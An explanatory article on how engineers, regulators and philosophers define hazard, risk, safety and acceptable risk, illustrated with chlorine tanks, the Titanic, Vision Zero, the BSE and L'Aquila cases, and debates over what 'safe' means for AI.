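# Safety and accepted risk in the adoption of powerful technologies

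## What hazard, risk, safety and acceptance mean

In engineering and public regulation, safety usually means that the risk from a product or activity is low enough for people to tolerate, and seldom that no risk remains. Reactors, airliners, cars, rockets, foods and AI systems can all still harm someone after their makers and regulators have taken every precaution they chose to take. People describe that situation either by calling the technology safe or by saying that someone has accepted the remaining risk. A neighbour who hears that a plant is safe learns something different from one who hears that the operator has accepted a small chance of killing her, even if the plant is the same. Deciding which description fits requires facts about the technology and careful use of a few terms.

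### Hazard, risk and residual risk

A hazard is something that can cause harm, regardless of how likely the harm is. A tank of chlorine that a waterworks keeps to disinfect drinking water is a hazard even when every valve is shut, because chlorine gas is poisonous. Risk is the chance of harm combined with its severity.

Much of the standard vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two federations of national standards bodies. Their guide for people who draft safety standards, *Safety aspects* (2014), is better known as Guide 51. It also defines risk as a combination of probability and severity. The probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. At the waterworks, these are the number of people who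 live and work downwind, how often a valve fails, and whether an alarm would give anyone time to leave.

The waterworks can reduce the risk in three ways, which ISO/IEC rank. Changing the design comes first, for instance by switching to a less dangerous disinfectant. Guards and protective devices come next, such as a leak detector that shuts the valve. Instructions to users come last. The methods are ranked this way because a safer design tends to keep working, while guards fail and people ignore instructions.

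Residual risk is the risk that remains once all the chosen measures are in place. It can be large, as when a company fits one cheap alarm and stops there. Calling a risk residual means that somebody has stopped reducing it, whether or not they stopped at the right point.

The word "risk" has several meanings, even in technical writing. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Hansson (2004) distinguishes five uses and illustrates them with smoking. The five include an unwanted event (lung cancer is a risk that smokers run), a cause (smoking is a health risk) and a probability (the risk that smoking will shorten a smoker's life may be as high as 50 per cent). Another comes from decision theory, where a decision is made "under risk" when the probabilities are known, as they roughly are for smoking.

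The fifth use, the usual one in professional risk analysis, is expected harm, or probability multiplied by severity. If an accident has a yearly probability *p* and would kill *N* people, the expected deaths are *p* × *N* a year. Where several different accidents could happen, the analyst adds up the products. The result is an average over many years or many similar plants, and the harm in any single year can be very different.

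### When nobody knows the odds

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and it includes the possibility that the risk calculation itself is wrong. A gambler with a fair die cannot tell which face will come up, but he knows the odds exactly. The engineer at the waterworks rarely knows the odds of a failure that well. She may have little data on that type of valve, or her model may leave out the way the tank will actually fail.

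Hansson argues that dice and coins are close to the only clear cases of known probabilities. Nearly every real decision about technology therefore involves epistemic uncertainty, and people who treat an expert's exact figure as a complete account of the risk have simplified the problem. For someone outside the field, he adds, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. Experts have been wrong before, and treating them as infallible is not a sign of rationality.

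His best illustration is a revolver. After opening it and checking it carefully, he can fairly say that he knows it is unloaded. Then somebody points it at his head and asks whether to pull the trigger. He says no, and now speaks of the probability that it is loaded. His evidence is the same, but the stakes are higher, and high stakes make it sensible to take seriously a doubt that one would otherwise ignore. Some authors therefore include uncertainty in the definition of risk, though the two-part ISO/IEC definition leaves it out.

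### What "safe" means

Absolute safety is the complete absence of risk. Relative safety is risk reduced to a level that people judge acceptable or tolerable.

In EHS Today's *On Acceptable Risk*, the safety engineers Fred Manuele and Bruce Main describe a training course whose participants, all safety practitioners, held that zero risk was the only legitimate goal at work. The instructor could not change their minds. Manuele and Main respond by quoting William Lowrance's book *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), which says that "nothing can be said to be absolutely safe", because anything can cause harm under some circumstances. Aiming for zero risk may still keep people trying, but it is useless as a test of safety because everything fails it, including both the waterworks and the untreated river.

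Lowrance treats safety as relative, defining a thing as safe if its risks are judged to be acceptable. Scientists and engineers can measure or estimate the risk. The public or its representatives must then decide whether it is acceptable, and further measurement cannot settle that question.

ISO/IEC Guide 51 has continued to define safety in terms of acceptable or tolerable risk through its revisions. The first edition defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". The second edition (1999) added that there can be no absolute safety. The current edition (2014) defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and tolerable risk as the level people accept in a given context based on "the current values of society". ISO/IEC began a periodic review of this edition in October 2024.

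In *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025), Ibrahim Habli, who works on the safety of autonomous systems at the University of York, proposes defining AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". He deliberately stays close to older definitions because he wants to keep established safety concepts in use despite the excitement about AI. He considers acceptability a social rather than technical notion, and asks to whom a supposedly acceptable risk is acceptable and given what else. He also holds that we can rarely, if ever, be certain of freedom from unacceptable risk, so a claim of safety should include a stated degree of confidence. He thinks the gaps in knowledge are especially wide for AI.

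None of these definitions is usable without a value judgement. Lowrance's requires somebody to judge the risks, ISO/IEC's depends on the values of a society, and Habli's requires a line between acceptable and unacceptable. Two inspectors could therefore agree on every figure for the chlorine tank and still disagree about whether it is safe, without either having miscalculated. But safety is not just a matter of taste, because a judgement based on badly wrong figures is worth little, however sincere it is.

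Values also affect an earlier step, the choice of which harms to count. ISO/IEC count injury to people and damage to property or the environment. Habli notes that some writers on AI safety would add discrimination, misinformation and threats to democratic institutions. A system judged safe under the ISO/IEC definition can therefore be judged unsafe under the broader one.

One passage in the current Guide 51 fits poorly with the rest. ISO/IEC warn that the public takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, and they sensibly advise writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". But they then explain "safe" as protection from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm". This leaves out recognized but unlikely hazards, such as a reactor meltdown, and failures that nobody has thought of. Neither would count against calling a plant safe, although either might carry a risk that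 no society would tolerate. The formal definition is better, but engineers still dispute whether to use the word "safe" at all.

### Accepting an option

Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) argued in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that strictly speaking people accept options rather than risks. Each option carries some risk along with its benefits and costs, but the phrase "acceptable risk" suggests that people accept or reject the risk alone.

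The town with the chlorine tank accepted disinfected water because the alternative on offer was untreated water, which would bring typhoid. Suppose a supplier now offers a disinfectant that works as well, costs about the same and cannot form a poisonous cloud. The tank would immediately stop being acceptable, even though its risk had not changed, because the town would have a safer option.

Acceptable risk, on this view, is the risk attached to the option that a decision-maker judges best, all things considered, so no level of risk is acceptable in itself. A one in a thousand chance of death may be acceptable in an operation for a fatal disease but not in a hair dye. Whoever draws up the list of options therefore has considerable influence over which risks are judged acceptable. If the council never considers the safer disinfectant, the tank will continue to seem acceptable. People who choose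 an option may still dislike its risk and want it lowered.

An EHS Today article describes NASA's requirement that new crewed spacecraft have a probability of losing the crew of no more than 1 in 10,000 missions. When a group of safety practitioners was asked whether this was acceptable, they answered overwhelmingly that it was not. Yet they could not agree to recommend stopping space flights, so they rejected the risk but kept the option. The same article calculates that the average American's chance of dying in a motor vehicle accident in 1999 was 1 in 6,800, and people went on driving. The two figures cannot be used to rank the activities, because one is per mission and the other per year, but they show that a probability alone does little to settle whether people will accept an activity.

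Early risk analysts looked for a level of risk that would be acceptable everywhere, often by comparison with risks that people already live with, such as natural background radiation. But a new risk adds to the old ones, so the fact that people put up with background radiation doesn't justify giving them a second dose of the same size. Numerical limits can still be useful, but somebody has to justify each one for a given kind of activity. According to *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025), academic researchers have moved the same way, from asking whether single risks are acceptable to asking about risky activities that also bring benefits, and more recently about the conditions under which one person may impose a risk on another.

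It is useful to distinguish "tolerable" from "acceptable", although ISO/IEC treat them as synonyms. A tolerable risk is one that people live with for the sake of a benefit, on condition that it is kept under review and reduced where practicable. Townspeople who find the tank acceptable have compared the options and picked one, while those who merely tolerate it also expect the waterworks to improve it later. ISO/IEC lean towards this second idea when they call for reviewing the tolerable level whenever new technology or knowledge makes an improvement economically feasible.

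### Two plants with the same expected deaths

Expected harm is the most common way to compare options, and an example shows how much it captures. Plant A has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 100 people. Plant B has a 1 in 100 chance each year of an accident that kills one person. The table is calculated on the assumption that each plant has at most one accident a year and the same odds every year.

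| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the accident | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Deaths if it happens | 100 | 1 |
| Expected deaths a year | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Expected deaths over 50 years | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of at least one accident in 50 years | about 0.5% | about 39.5% |

The two plants have the same number of expected deaths. Many people would still rather live near Plant B, and some regulators set stricter limits for accidents that can kill many people at once.

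There is a reasonable case that they are wrong. Each death is as bad for the person who dies whether or not others die in the same hour. With a fixed budget, a regulator who spends more to prevent one expected death at Plant A than at Plant B will save fewer lives on average. By this argument, anyone who cares about the victims should be neutral between the plants.

The sum may have left out some harms. Van de Poel lists the worst possible outcome among the factors that affect which risks people will accept, along with whether the damage can be controlled and repaired. A hundred deaths in one afternoon may overwhelm the local hospital and leave a village without most of its working adults, and a death count misses these further harms. Someone who believes in expected harm can account for them by giving the large accident a higher severity, in which case the plants' expected harms were never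 equal.

Epistemic uncertainty can raise expected deaths equally at both plants, but an error in the analysis would be discovered much sooner at Plant B. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the analysts have overlooked something, and that if they have, the accident is a hundred times likelier than they calculated. For Plant A the yearly chance becomes 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.0002, which doubles the expected deaths. Expected deaths at Plant B double as well. But at Plant B a hundredfold error means a death every year, so the operator would discover it within the first year. At Plant A it means one accident a century on average, so the plant could run for decades on a badly wrong figure, and the first evidence of the error might be an accident that kills a hundred people.

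The preference can also flip depending on who bears the risk. If 100 people live beside each plant and Plant B's single victim could equally be any of them, everyone faces the same yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 at either plant. If the victim would always be the one worker who cleans the furnace, he faces a chance of 1 in 100 and his neighbours face none. Many people would then think Plant B worse, and they would want to know whether he understood the danger and was free to refuse the job. Van de Poel counts voluntariness and the distribution of risks and benefits as legitimate ethical concerns. He is more doubtful about some other factors that sway people, such as how familiar or visible a risk is, and allows that giving weight to those may be irrational.

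## Deciding whether to call a technology safe or its risk accepted

If "safe" just means "of acceptable risk", as Lowrance proposed, then the two descriptions differ only in tone. The waterworks would be reporting the same fact whether it told its neighbours that the chlorine tank is safe or that the town has accepted its risk. Official aviation language uses "safety" in this sense. A slide from Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish transport agency, quotes a definition of safety as risk controlled "to an acceptable level".

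People who work in safety do not share one definition of it. In *What is safety?*, Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell (2025) put that question to 518 people in North American industry, about half of them safety professionals, and found no common answer. Some engineers use the word in its absolute sense. Nancy Leveson, quoted by Ladkin, defines safety as "freedom from accidents or losses". Ordinary speakers seem to use the word less strictly. In *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2015) found that people often use "safe" in the comparative, which makes little sense if safety is all or nothing.

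Even if safety comes in degrees, it may still differ from acceptable risk. Philosophers have given two reasons to think so, one about benefits and one about knowledge.

### Acceptable but not safe

Whether a risk is acceptable depends on the benefits of taking it, but whether an activity is safe does not seem to. Before Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the top of Everest in 1953, at least eight expeditions had tried and at least thirteen people had died on them. The climbers may have been right to think the summit was worth the risk, but the climb was not safe. People who fled slavery in the American South before the Civil War faced severe punishment and sometimes death. The risk was acceptable given what they were leaving, but the escape was still very dangerous.

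A technology's risk can also become unacceptable without the technology becoming less safe. The offer of a safer disinfectant made the risk of the chlorine tank unacceptable, but it would be odd to say that the offer made the tank less safe.

A defender of Lowrance's definition can answer that "acceptable" should refer to a general standard that a society sets for a type of activity, not to what one person or town agrees to. Climbing Everest would then be unsafe because it fails any standard we would apply to a leisure activity. This is a reasonable revision, but it means that the two descriptions are no longer interchangeable. "Safe" now means that the risk is below some limit, and "accepted" means that somebody thought the risk worth running, so a technology can be safe without its risk being accepted, or unsafe even though its risk is accepted.

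### Low risk on weak evidence

In *Safety is more than the antonym of risk* (2006), Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson accept that a thing becomes less safe as harm becomes more likely or more severe, but argue that safety also requires low epistemic uncertainty. On their view, a low calculated risk is not enough when the calculation rests on poor evidence. Möller had already objected in *Analysing Safety* (2005) that defining safety as the inverse of risk "leaves out the crucial aspect of deficiencies in knowledge".

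A walker comes to two wooden bridges in a jungle. Local villagers say that bridges like the first collapse less than once in 10,000 crossings. A team of scientists inspects the second and estimates its chance of collapse at 1 in 5,000. The estimated risk is at least twice as high for the second bridge, yet many people would rather cross it and would call it safer.

A critic can explain that preference without adding anything to the definition of safety. On the Bayesian view, a probability expresses how strongly a person believes something given everything she knows, including how far she trusts her sources. Suppose the walker thinks there is a 98 per cent chance that the villagers' figure of 1 in 10,000 is right and a 2 per cent chance that the bridge really fails once in 100 crossings. Her own probability of a collapse is then 0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.01, or about 1 in 3,400. That is worse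 than the scientists' figure, so the first bridge is riskier. The two bridges would be equally risky if she thought the villagers had about a 1 per cent chance of being wrong.

The 2 per cent is a guess, because the walker has no record of how often villagers misjudge bridges. If she had picked half a per cent, she would have reached the opposite conclusion. Möller and his colleagues think that inventing a number hides her ignorance, and they would rather she admitted that she knows little about the first bridge. The Bayesian can fairly reply that she has to cross one of the bridges, and that we can infer from her choice roughly how much she doubted the villagers.

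### The unsinkable ship

Hansson uses the *Titanic* to illustrate the harm that ignoring such doubts can do. Its builders divided the hull into sixteen watertight compartments, and the ship could stay afloat with four of them flooded. Because they believed it was unsinkable, they gave it lifeboats for only about half of the people on board. About 1,500 people died when it sank in April 1912.

Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A probabilistic risk analysis, which estimates the chance of each way the ship might fail, gives an extremely low chance of sinking. Based on that result, a cost-benefit analysis shows that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save. The money would save far more people elsewhere, so the analysts recommend leaving the lifeboats out. Hansson thinks a good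 engineer should refuse, because the calculations may be wrong and the result would be disastrous if they were.

A small chance that the analysts are wrong could be enough to change their answer. If society will spend up to $10 million to save a life, lifeboats that cost $1,000 million per life saved are 100 times too expensive. They would be worth buying if the true chance of sinking were 100 times the calculated one. If the analysts put the chance of sinking during the ship's working life at 1 in 100,000, the threshold for buying lifeboats would be 1 in 1,000. An owner who saw a 1 per cent chance that the analysts had missed a serious flaw, and who thought that a ship with such a flaw had a 1 in 10 chance of sinking, would already have reached that threshold, since 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.

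A cost-benefit analysis that includes the chance of a missed flaw might therefore recommend lifeboats. This weakens the example as an attack on cost-benefit analysis, but it also shows how much the result depends on a figure that nobody can measure. An owner who instead put that chance at 1 in 10,000 would leave the lifeboats ashore, even though they would protect the passengers whichever estimate was right. Hansson says it is difficult to see how a calculation could be accurately adjusted for the possibility that it is itself wrong.

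Hansson's advice needs a limit, because the lifeboats might fail too. A second ship following the first across the Atlantic would then save lives, but nobody proposes one because it would double the cost of every voyage. Lifeboats are worth buying because they cost little compared with the ship and work whatever the reason for its sinking, including reasons its designers never imagined. The decision should therefore still take cost into account, but Hansson's example shows that it should not rest on the calculated probability alone.

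Since the nineteenth century, engineers have used safety factors, which make a structure stronger than the calculations require. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can carry twice the heaviest load its designers expect. The extra strength covers unexpectedly heavy loads and weak materials, for which there may be some statistics, but also bad theories, unknown ways of failing and human error. Even the available statistics are inadequate for the rare cases that matter most. Test results on a material may fit two probability curves equally well, while the curves give very different chances of an exceptionally weak piece.

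Sweden plans to bury its nuclear waste in deep rock, in copper canisters surrounded by a layer of clay. By the usual standards of probabilistic analysis, the full series of barriers is unnecessary, but if the copper fails for a reason missing from the calculations, the clay may still hold the waste. Hansson (2009), in *From the casino to the jungle*, uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for treating such decisions as if the odds were known, as they are at a roulette table.

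*Safety and decision-making* concludes from such engineering principles that an adequate concept of safety must include the reduction of uncertainty. This goes slightly beyond the evidence. Engineers may add barriers simply because they know that they make mistakes and that unlikely failures can still happen. Their habits show that they are cautious about low estimates of risk, which is compatible with several definitions of "safe".

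### Aven's reply

Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, answered Möller, Hansson and Peterson by changing the definition of risk. His *Risk analysis and management. Basic concepts and principles* lists as myths the claims that risk equals expected harm and that probabilities can express risk. He prefers to define risk as the possible consequences of an activity together with the uncertainty about them. On that definition, poor knowledge of the jungle bridge is already part of its risk. "Safe" can then go back to meaning that the risk is acceptable, without a separate condition about uncertainty.

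The two sides would give almost the same advice about a real ship or bridge. Both would refuse to call it safe just because a weak model produced a low risk figure. They disagree about whether the term "risk" should include the uncertainty or whether the uncertainty should be described separately, which makes little difference for most purposes.

ISO/IEC Guide 51 takes half of each position by leaving uncertainty out of risk while equating safety with tolerable risk. A manufacturer who follows it literally can call a product safe as soon as the calculated risk is low enough, however little anyone knows about the product. Neither Aven nor his opponents would allow that. A reader who sees the sentence "the risk is acceptable, so it is safe" should therefore check whether the writer counted the chance that the analysis is wrong.

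Aven's version is also still open to the argument from benefits. Even if we count uncertainty as part of the risk, climbing Everest is not safe just because the climbers find it worthwhile.

### Refusing to accept any deaths

In 1997 the Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero, a road policy whose long-term goal is that nobody should die or suffer serious injury in road traffic. The policy treats every road death as ethically unacceptable. A minister who follows it cannot call the roads safe while people are dying on them, or say that the country has accepted those deaths in return for being able to drive.

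Earlier policy had more or less openly accepted some deaths in exchange for mobility, and planners tended to blame road users, to whom studies attributed about 95 per cent of crashes. Vision Zero assumes that people will go on making mistakes, and it gives road builders and car makers the ultimate responsibility for a system in which those mistakes do not kill. They do not have to prevent every crash. Sweden built many more roundabouts, which tend to cause more collisions than traffic lights do but at lower speeds, so far fewer people die. It also divided three-lane roads with central barriers, which prevent head-on collisions and cut deaths there by around 80 per cent.

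One argument for a target of zero injuries is that any higher target implies that some injuries are acceptable. Emmit Nelson, who chaired a task force on accidents for the American construction industry, illustrated this with an imaginary firm that has 100 employees and five serious injuries in a year. The upset owner announces a target of no more than two for the next year. Nelson asks how many of the 100 employees believe, on the first working day of January, that the target allows them to have an injury. His answer is all 100, because each could be one of the two.

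This is clever but not quite fair to the owner. A target of two is a forecast of what the firm can manage, and nobody at the meeting would have thought he was permitting two injuries. But it does commit him to calling the year a success if two people are badly hurt. A target of zero also has a drawback, because one injury in January means the firm has already missed it. Sidney Dekker and colleagues (2016) warn that workers under such policies may hide injuries to avoid blame, and managers may hide them to protect their bonuses. The reported figures would then improve while the work stayed just as dangerous.

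Deaths are much harder to hide. Sweden's road deaths fell by 59 per cent, from 541 in 1997 to 221 in 2019. The improvement then stalled, and the country recorded 229 in 2023.

The fall in Swedish road deaths does not show how much Vision Zero achieved. Deaths had been declining before 1997, cars throughout Europe became safer for their occupants, and hospitals became better at treating the injured. Great Britain had no national policy of this kind, and its road deaths roughly halved over the same period. Trafikverket's *How dreams can become reality*, the Swedish road authority's book in praise of the policy, concedes that nobody knows exactly how many lives it has saved. The evidence is better for particular measures, such as the median barriers, because researchers can compare the same stretch of road before and after. Vision Zero may deserve credit for getting such measures built, but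 a country could build them without the policy.

Supporters of zero targets also cite the construction of the venues for the 2012 London Olympics. Managers took a "zero tolerance" approach to unsafe conditions, and nobody died in 80 million hours of work, or about 40,000 years of full-time work. British construction at the time had roughly 2 deaths a year for every 100,000 workers. At that rate, a project of that size would have had about 0.8 deaths on average and a 45 per cent chance of none, so luck could easily explain the result.

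The most serious objection to Vision Zero is its cost. Rune Elvik, a Norwegian road safety researcher, argued in 1999 that money spent on reducing road deaths towards zero would have to be taken from other uses, some of which also prevent deaths, so total mortality could rise. If a barrier on a quiet road would save one life and the same money would save three in a hospital, an official who builds the barrier because she considers road deaths unacceptable lets two more people die than if she had funded the hospital.

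Defenders reply that Vision Zero has never put road safety above everything else, since that would mean closing the roads. Sweden compromises on safety for the sake of cost and convenience, as every other country does, but it regards these compromises as temporary and unsatisfactory. Defenders compare this approach with the law on killing. Police forces have limited budgets and fail to prevent some killings, but none of them aims for an economically optimal number of manslaughters.

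The reply works as a defence of the goal, but a government still has to decide how to spend this year's budget. If it leaves a dangerous road unrepaired to pay for a hospital, it is living with a risk for the sake of a benefit, whatever it calls that decision. In this reference's terms, the risk is tolerable rather than acceptable, because the government has promised to keep reducing it. People can hold the government to that promise, but the promise does not answer Elvik's question about which lives to save first.

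### When officials say "safe"

British ministers took the opposite approach to beef. Vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. In February 1989 a government working party led by the zoologist Richard Southwood judged the disease most unlikely to affect people, but added that the implications would be extremely serious if that judgement was wrong.

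Over the following years, ministers and officials repeated the reassurance much more often than the warning. In May 1990, after a cat had died of a similar disease, the government's chief medical officer said everyone could eat beef safely. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably passed to humans as a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which has since killed 178 people in Britain.

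The government then set up the BSE Inquiry under the judge Lord Phillips, which reported in October 2000. It found that the government had not lied. Ministers believed that the risk to people was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. The Inquiry still judged the campaign of reassurance a mistake. When the truth came out, the public felt betrayed and lost confidence in official statements about other risks too.

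Calling beef "safe" did particular damage because it left out a condition. From November 1989, slaughterhouses had to remove the brain, spinal cord and other tissues most likely to carry BSE. The government could defend the claim that beef was probably safe if slaughterhouses did this properly, but in 1995 inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses. Someone who heard that beef was safe could easily think that BSE was harmless to humans, and members of the public and slaughterhouse workers who believed this had little reason to insist on careful inspection.

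Reassurance had faster effects in L'Aquila, in central Italy. By late March 2009, small earthquakes had frightened the town for months. On 31 March a national commission of experts met there to discuss them. Around the time of the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the civil protection agency, told a television interviewer that the scientific community saw no danger because the small shocks were releasing energy. He agreed that residents might as well have a glass of wine. Six days after the meeting, a stronger earthquake killed more than 300 people.

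His explanation was wrong, because small shocks do not use up the energy for a large one. If anything, they make a large one somewhat more likely, although the chance on any given day stays small. Relatives testified that people who used to leave their houses after a tremor had stayed inside on the night of the earthquake because of what officials had told them. In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld that outcome in 2015.

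The conviction that survived was about reassuring the public, though many people outside Italy thought the trial was about scientists failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do. De Bernardinis could truthfully have said that a large earthquake was unlikely that week, that nobody could rule one out, and that old stone houses would be dangerous if one came. People could then have decided for themselves whether to sleep outdoors.

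The two cases can't be used to estimate how often official reassurance is wrong, because nobody holds an inquiry when the reassurance turns out to be right. But they show that calling something "safe" can change what people do to protect themselves, so using the word mistakenly can add to the harm.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Officials often defend plain reassurance by arguing that people will stop trusting them if they admit doubts. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), using five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. Participants read short texts on topics such as unemployment, migration or global warming. Some saw a single figure, some saw it with a numerical range, and some read in words that the true figure might be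 higher or lower.

People noticed the uncertainty, but it reduced their trust in the figures and the source only slightly, and mostly when it was expressed in words. John Kerr and colleagues (2023) later repeated the test in several countries and again found that a numerical range reduced trust little or not at all. Readers who see "between 100 and 140" may assume that somebody has measured the uncertainty, whereas those told only that "there is some uncertainty" have to guess how large it is.

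Admitting that the evidence is poor seems to reduce trust more. Claudia Schneider and colleagues (2021) showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about whether eye protection reduces the spread of COVID-19. Those who also read that the quality of the evidence was low trusted the information less than those who read nothing about its quality. The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is conventionally considered small but not negligible. This reaction is arguably right, since people should rely less on weak evidence.

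These experiments measured trust as soon as people heard the message, but the beef ministers lost trust years after giving theirs. Eleonore Batteux and colleagues (2022) tested a situation closer to the ministers'. They gave 328 British adults either a confident or an openly uncertain government announcement about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked, then gave everyone information that contradicted it. Trust fell about a third of a standard deviation further among those who had read the confident version. So an official who admits doubt may lose a little trust at first but avoid losing more if the news turns bad.

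These results give little support to the fear that candour destroys trust, but they do not settle what the waterworks should tell its neighbours. Unemployment figures pose no physical danger to the people who read about them, and an experiment that lasts a few minutes cannot reproduce years of living beside a chlorine tank.

### How far the word can stretch

The meaning of "safe" also depends on which harms a speaker has in mind. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American policy documents. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) counted discrimination and bias among the harms that a safe AI system should avoid. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, dealt mainly with mass casualties and very large financial damage. As Wang points out, a system could be safe under either document and unsafe under the other.

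Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with the broad abilities of a human mind. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, follows his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky in calling an AGI "safe" if deploying it carries no more than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. This use of the word would surprise almost anyone outside his field. A system that only just met the standard could have an expected death toll of more than 500 million.

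Soares does not think such odds are good. He expects AGI built with present methods to kill nearly everyone, so he thinks getting the chance down to a half would be most of the work of solving the problem. He compares it to a randomized algorithm that gives the right answer 51 per cent of the time, which is fairly easy to make much more reliable. He also requires the system to be powerful enough to end the period in which somebody else might build a deadly one, so a harmless but useless AGI would not count as a solution.

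A procedure that is right 51 per cent of the time can be improved by running it many times and taking the majority answer. About 13,500 independent runs will make the majority right 99 per cent of the time. The comparison with AGI is weak because nobody can run an AGI again after it has killed a billion people. Soares may still be right that whoever reached 50 per cent would understand the problem well enough to go much further, but that is a guess about how the research would go, and the mathematics of repeated trials does not support it.

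His definition makes some sense as a milestone for researchers who share his pessimism, but it would badly mislead the public, as he more or less says himself. He prefers the term "alignment", meaning AI that pursues the goals its makers intend, because people hear "safety" as a promise never to take risks. The example shows that knowing a speaker has defined "safe" is little help without knowing the number in the definition.

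### Four claims to choose from

In 1990 a British minister called beef "safe", which made it hard to tell whether he meant that there was no hazard, that the risk was small, or that cheap beef was worth the risk. He could have said that nobody knew whether BSE could infect people, that scientists thought it unlikely, and that slaughterhouses were removing the riskiest tissues in case the scientists were wrong. This would have been accurate and would have given the public a reason to care whether slaughterhouses removed those tissues.

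The table separates four claims about a technology, any of which people might take to mean "it is safe" in conversation. The claims need different evidence, so evidence for one may not support another. For example, a long list of benefits does not show that a risk is below a limit.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| No known hazard | A record of who looked for hazards, how, and for how long, with reason to think that the search would have found a serious one | Nobody looked, or the harm takes longer to appear than the search lasted |
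| Risk below a stated limit | The limit and the reason for it; an estimate with its range of error; tests of the main assumptions; protection in case the estimate is wrong | A low figure from an untested model, or a condition of use that people do not meet |
| Risk accepted for a stated benefit | An estimate of the risk; evidence that the benefit is real; the alternatives considered; the names of those who accepted the risk and those who bear it | A safer option that nobody considered, or benefits that go to one group while another bears the risk |
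| Risk unknown | An account of what investigators have and have not tested; why they cannot give a useful estimate; what precautions apply in the meantime | Existing data that would support an estimate, or a later statement that treats the lack of evidence as good news |

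## Setting the level of risk that will be accepted

Before the waterworks can claim that the risk from its chlorine tank is below a limit, somebody has to choose the limit. Fischhoff and colleagues compared three ways of choosing one. With professional judgement, experts such as engineers use their training and the codes of their trade to decide what is safe enough. With "bootstrapping", analysts look for a level of risk that society has lived with in the past and apply it to the new case. With formal analysis, they list the options, put a value on each consequence and calculate which option is best.

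An engineer relying on professional judgement would fit the same valves and alarms as well-run waterworks. Someone using bootstrapping might ask whether the tank was more dangerous than the petrol station the neighbours already live beside. A cost-benefit analyst would compare the price of each alarm with the value of the lives it could be expected to save.

Fischhoff and colleagues rated the approaches on seven qualities, including logical soundness, practicality and political acceptability, and found none of them a reliable guide. An engineer knows more about valves than the neighbours do but has no special authority on how much danger the neighbours should accept. A petrol station used as a benchmark may itself be too close to the houses. A cost-benefit analyst must choose which consequences to count, and that choice may affect the answer more than the arithmetic does. Because each method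 tends to favour particular interests, Fischhoff and colleagues regarded the choice of method as a political decision.

They also warned that people may have no settled opinion about an unfamiliar danger, so a small change in the question can change their answer. This is a problem for formal analysis, which often uses surveys of what people would pay to avoid a risk. They advised combining methods, and most of the limits regulators now use do combine several.

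### Reading acceptable risk from behaviour

The American engineer Chauncey Starr made the most ambitious attempt at bootstrapping in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He assumed that society had found by trial and error acceptable balances between benefits and deaths. If so, researchers could use accident statistics to learn how much risk people accept for a given benefit without asking them.

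Starr estimated that the public would accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The acceptable risk also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would tolerate eight times the risk from an activity that was twice as beneficial. He also proposed that people judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease. As activities such as driving became safer, more people took them up, until nearly everyone took part and the risk levelled off near the risk from disease.

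In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) repeated Starr's analysis with his data and could not reproduce his results. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the 1.8 power of the benefit in the best-fitting curve. The data for involuntary activities consisted of four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so that point's position was arbitrary, and without it risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit. Doubling the benefit would therefore multiply the acceptable risk by about 3.5 for voluntary activities and about 64 for involuntary ones. The two fitted curves also crossed, so the ratio between them was not a constant 1,000.

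Starr claimed that the risk people accept rises with the cube of the benefit, and part of his evidence was that miners in more dangerous jobs earned more. Otway and Cohen pointed out that most of a miner's wage pays for his labour and would be due even in a perfectly safe mine. When they subtracted $2 an hour for that labour, the remaining pay rose roughly in proportion to the risk. Small coal mines had more accidents than large ones and paid less, so danger was not the only thing that affected wages.

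The benefits were just as uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year for each American by estimating how much of the economy would disappear without it. Otway and Cohen used the utilities' sales instead and got at most $100. Their point was that two reasonable methods could give answers ten times apart, and they did not claim that their own figure was better. Starr had attached caveats to his results, but people who cited him often left them out.

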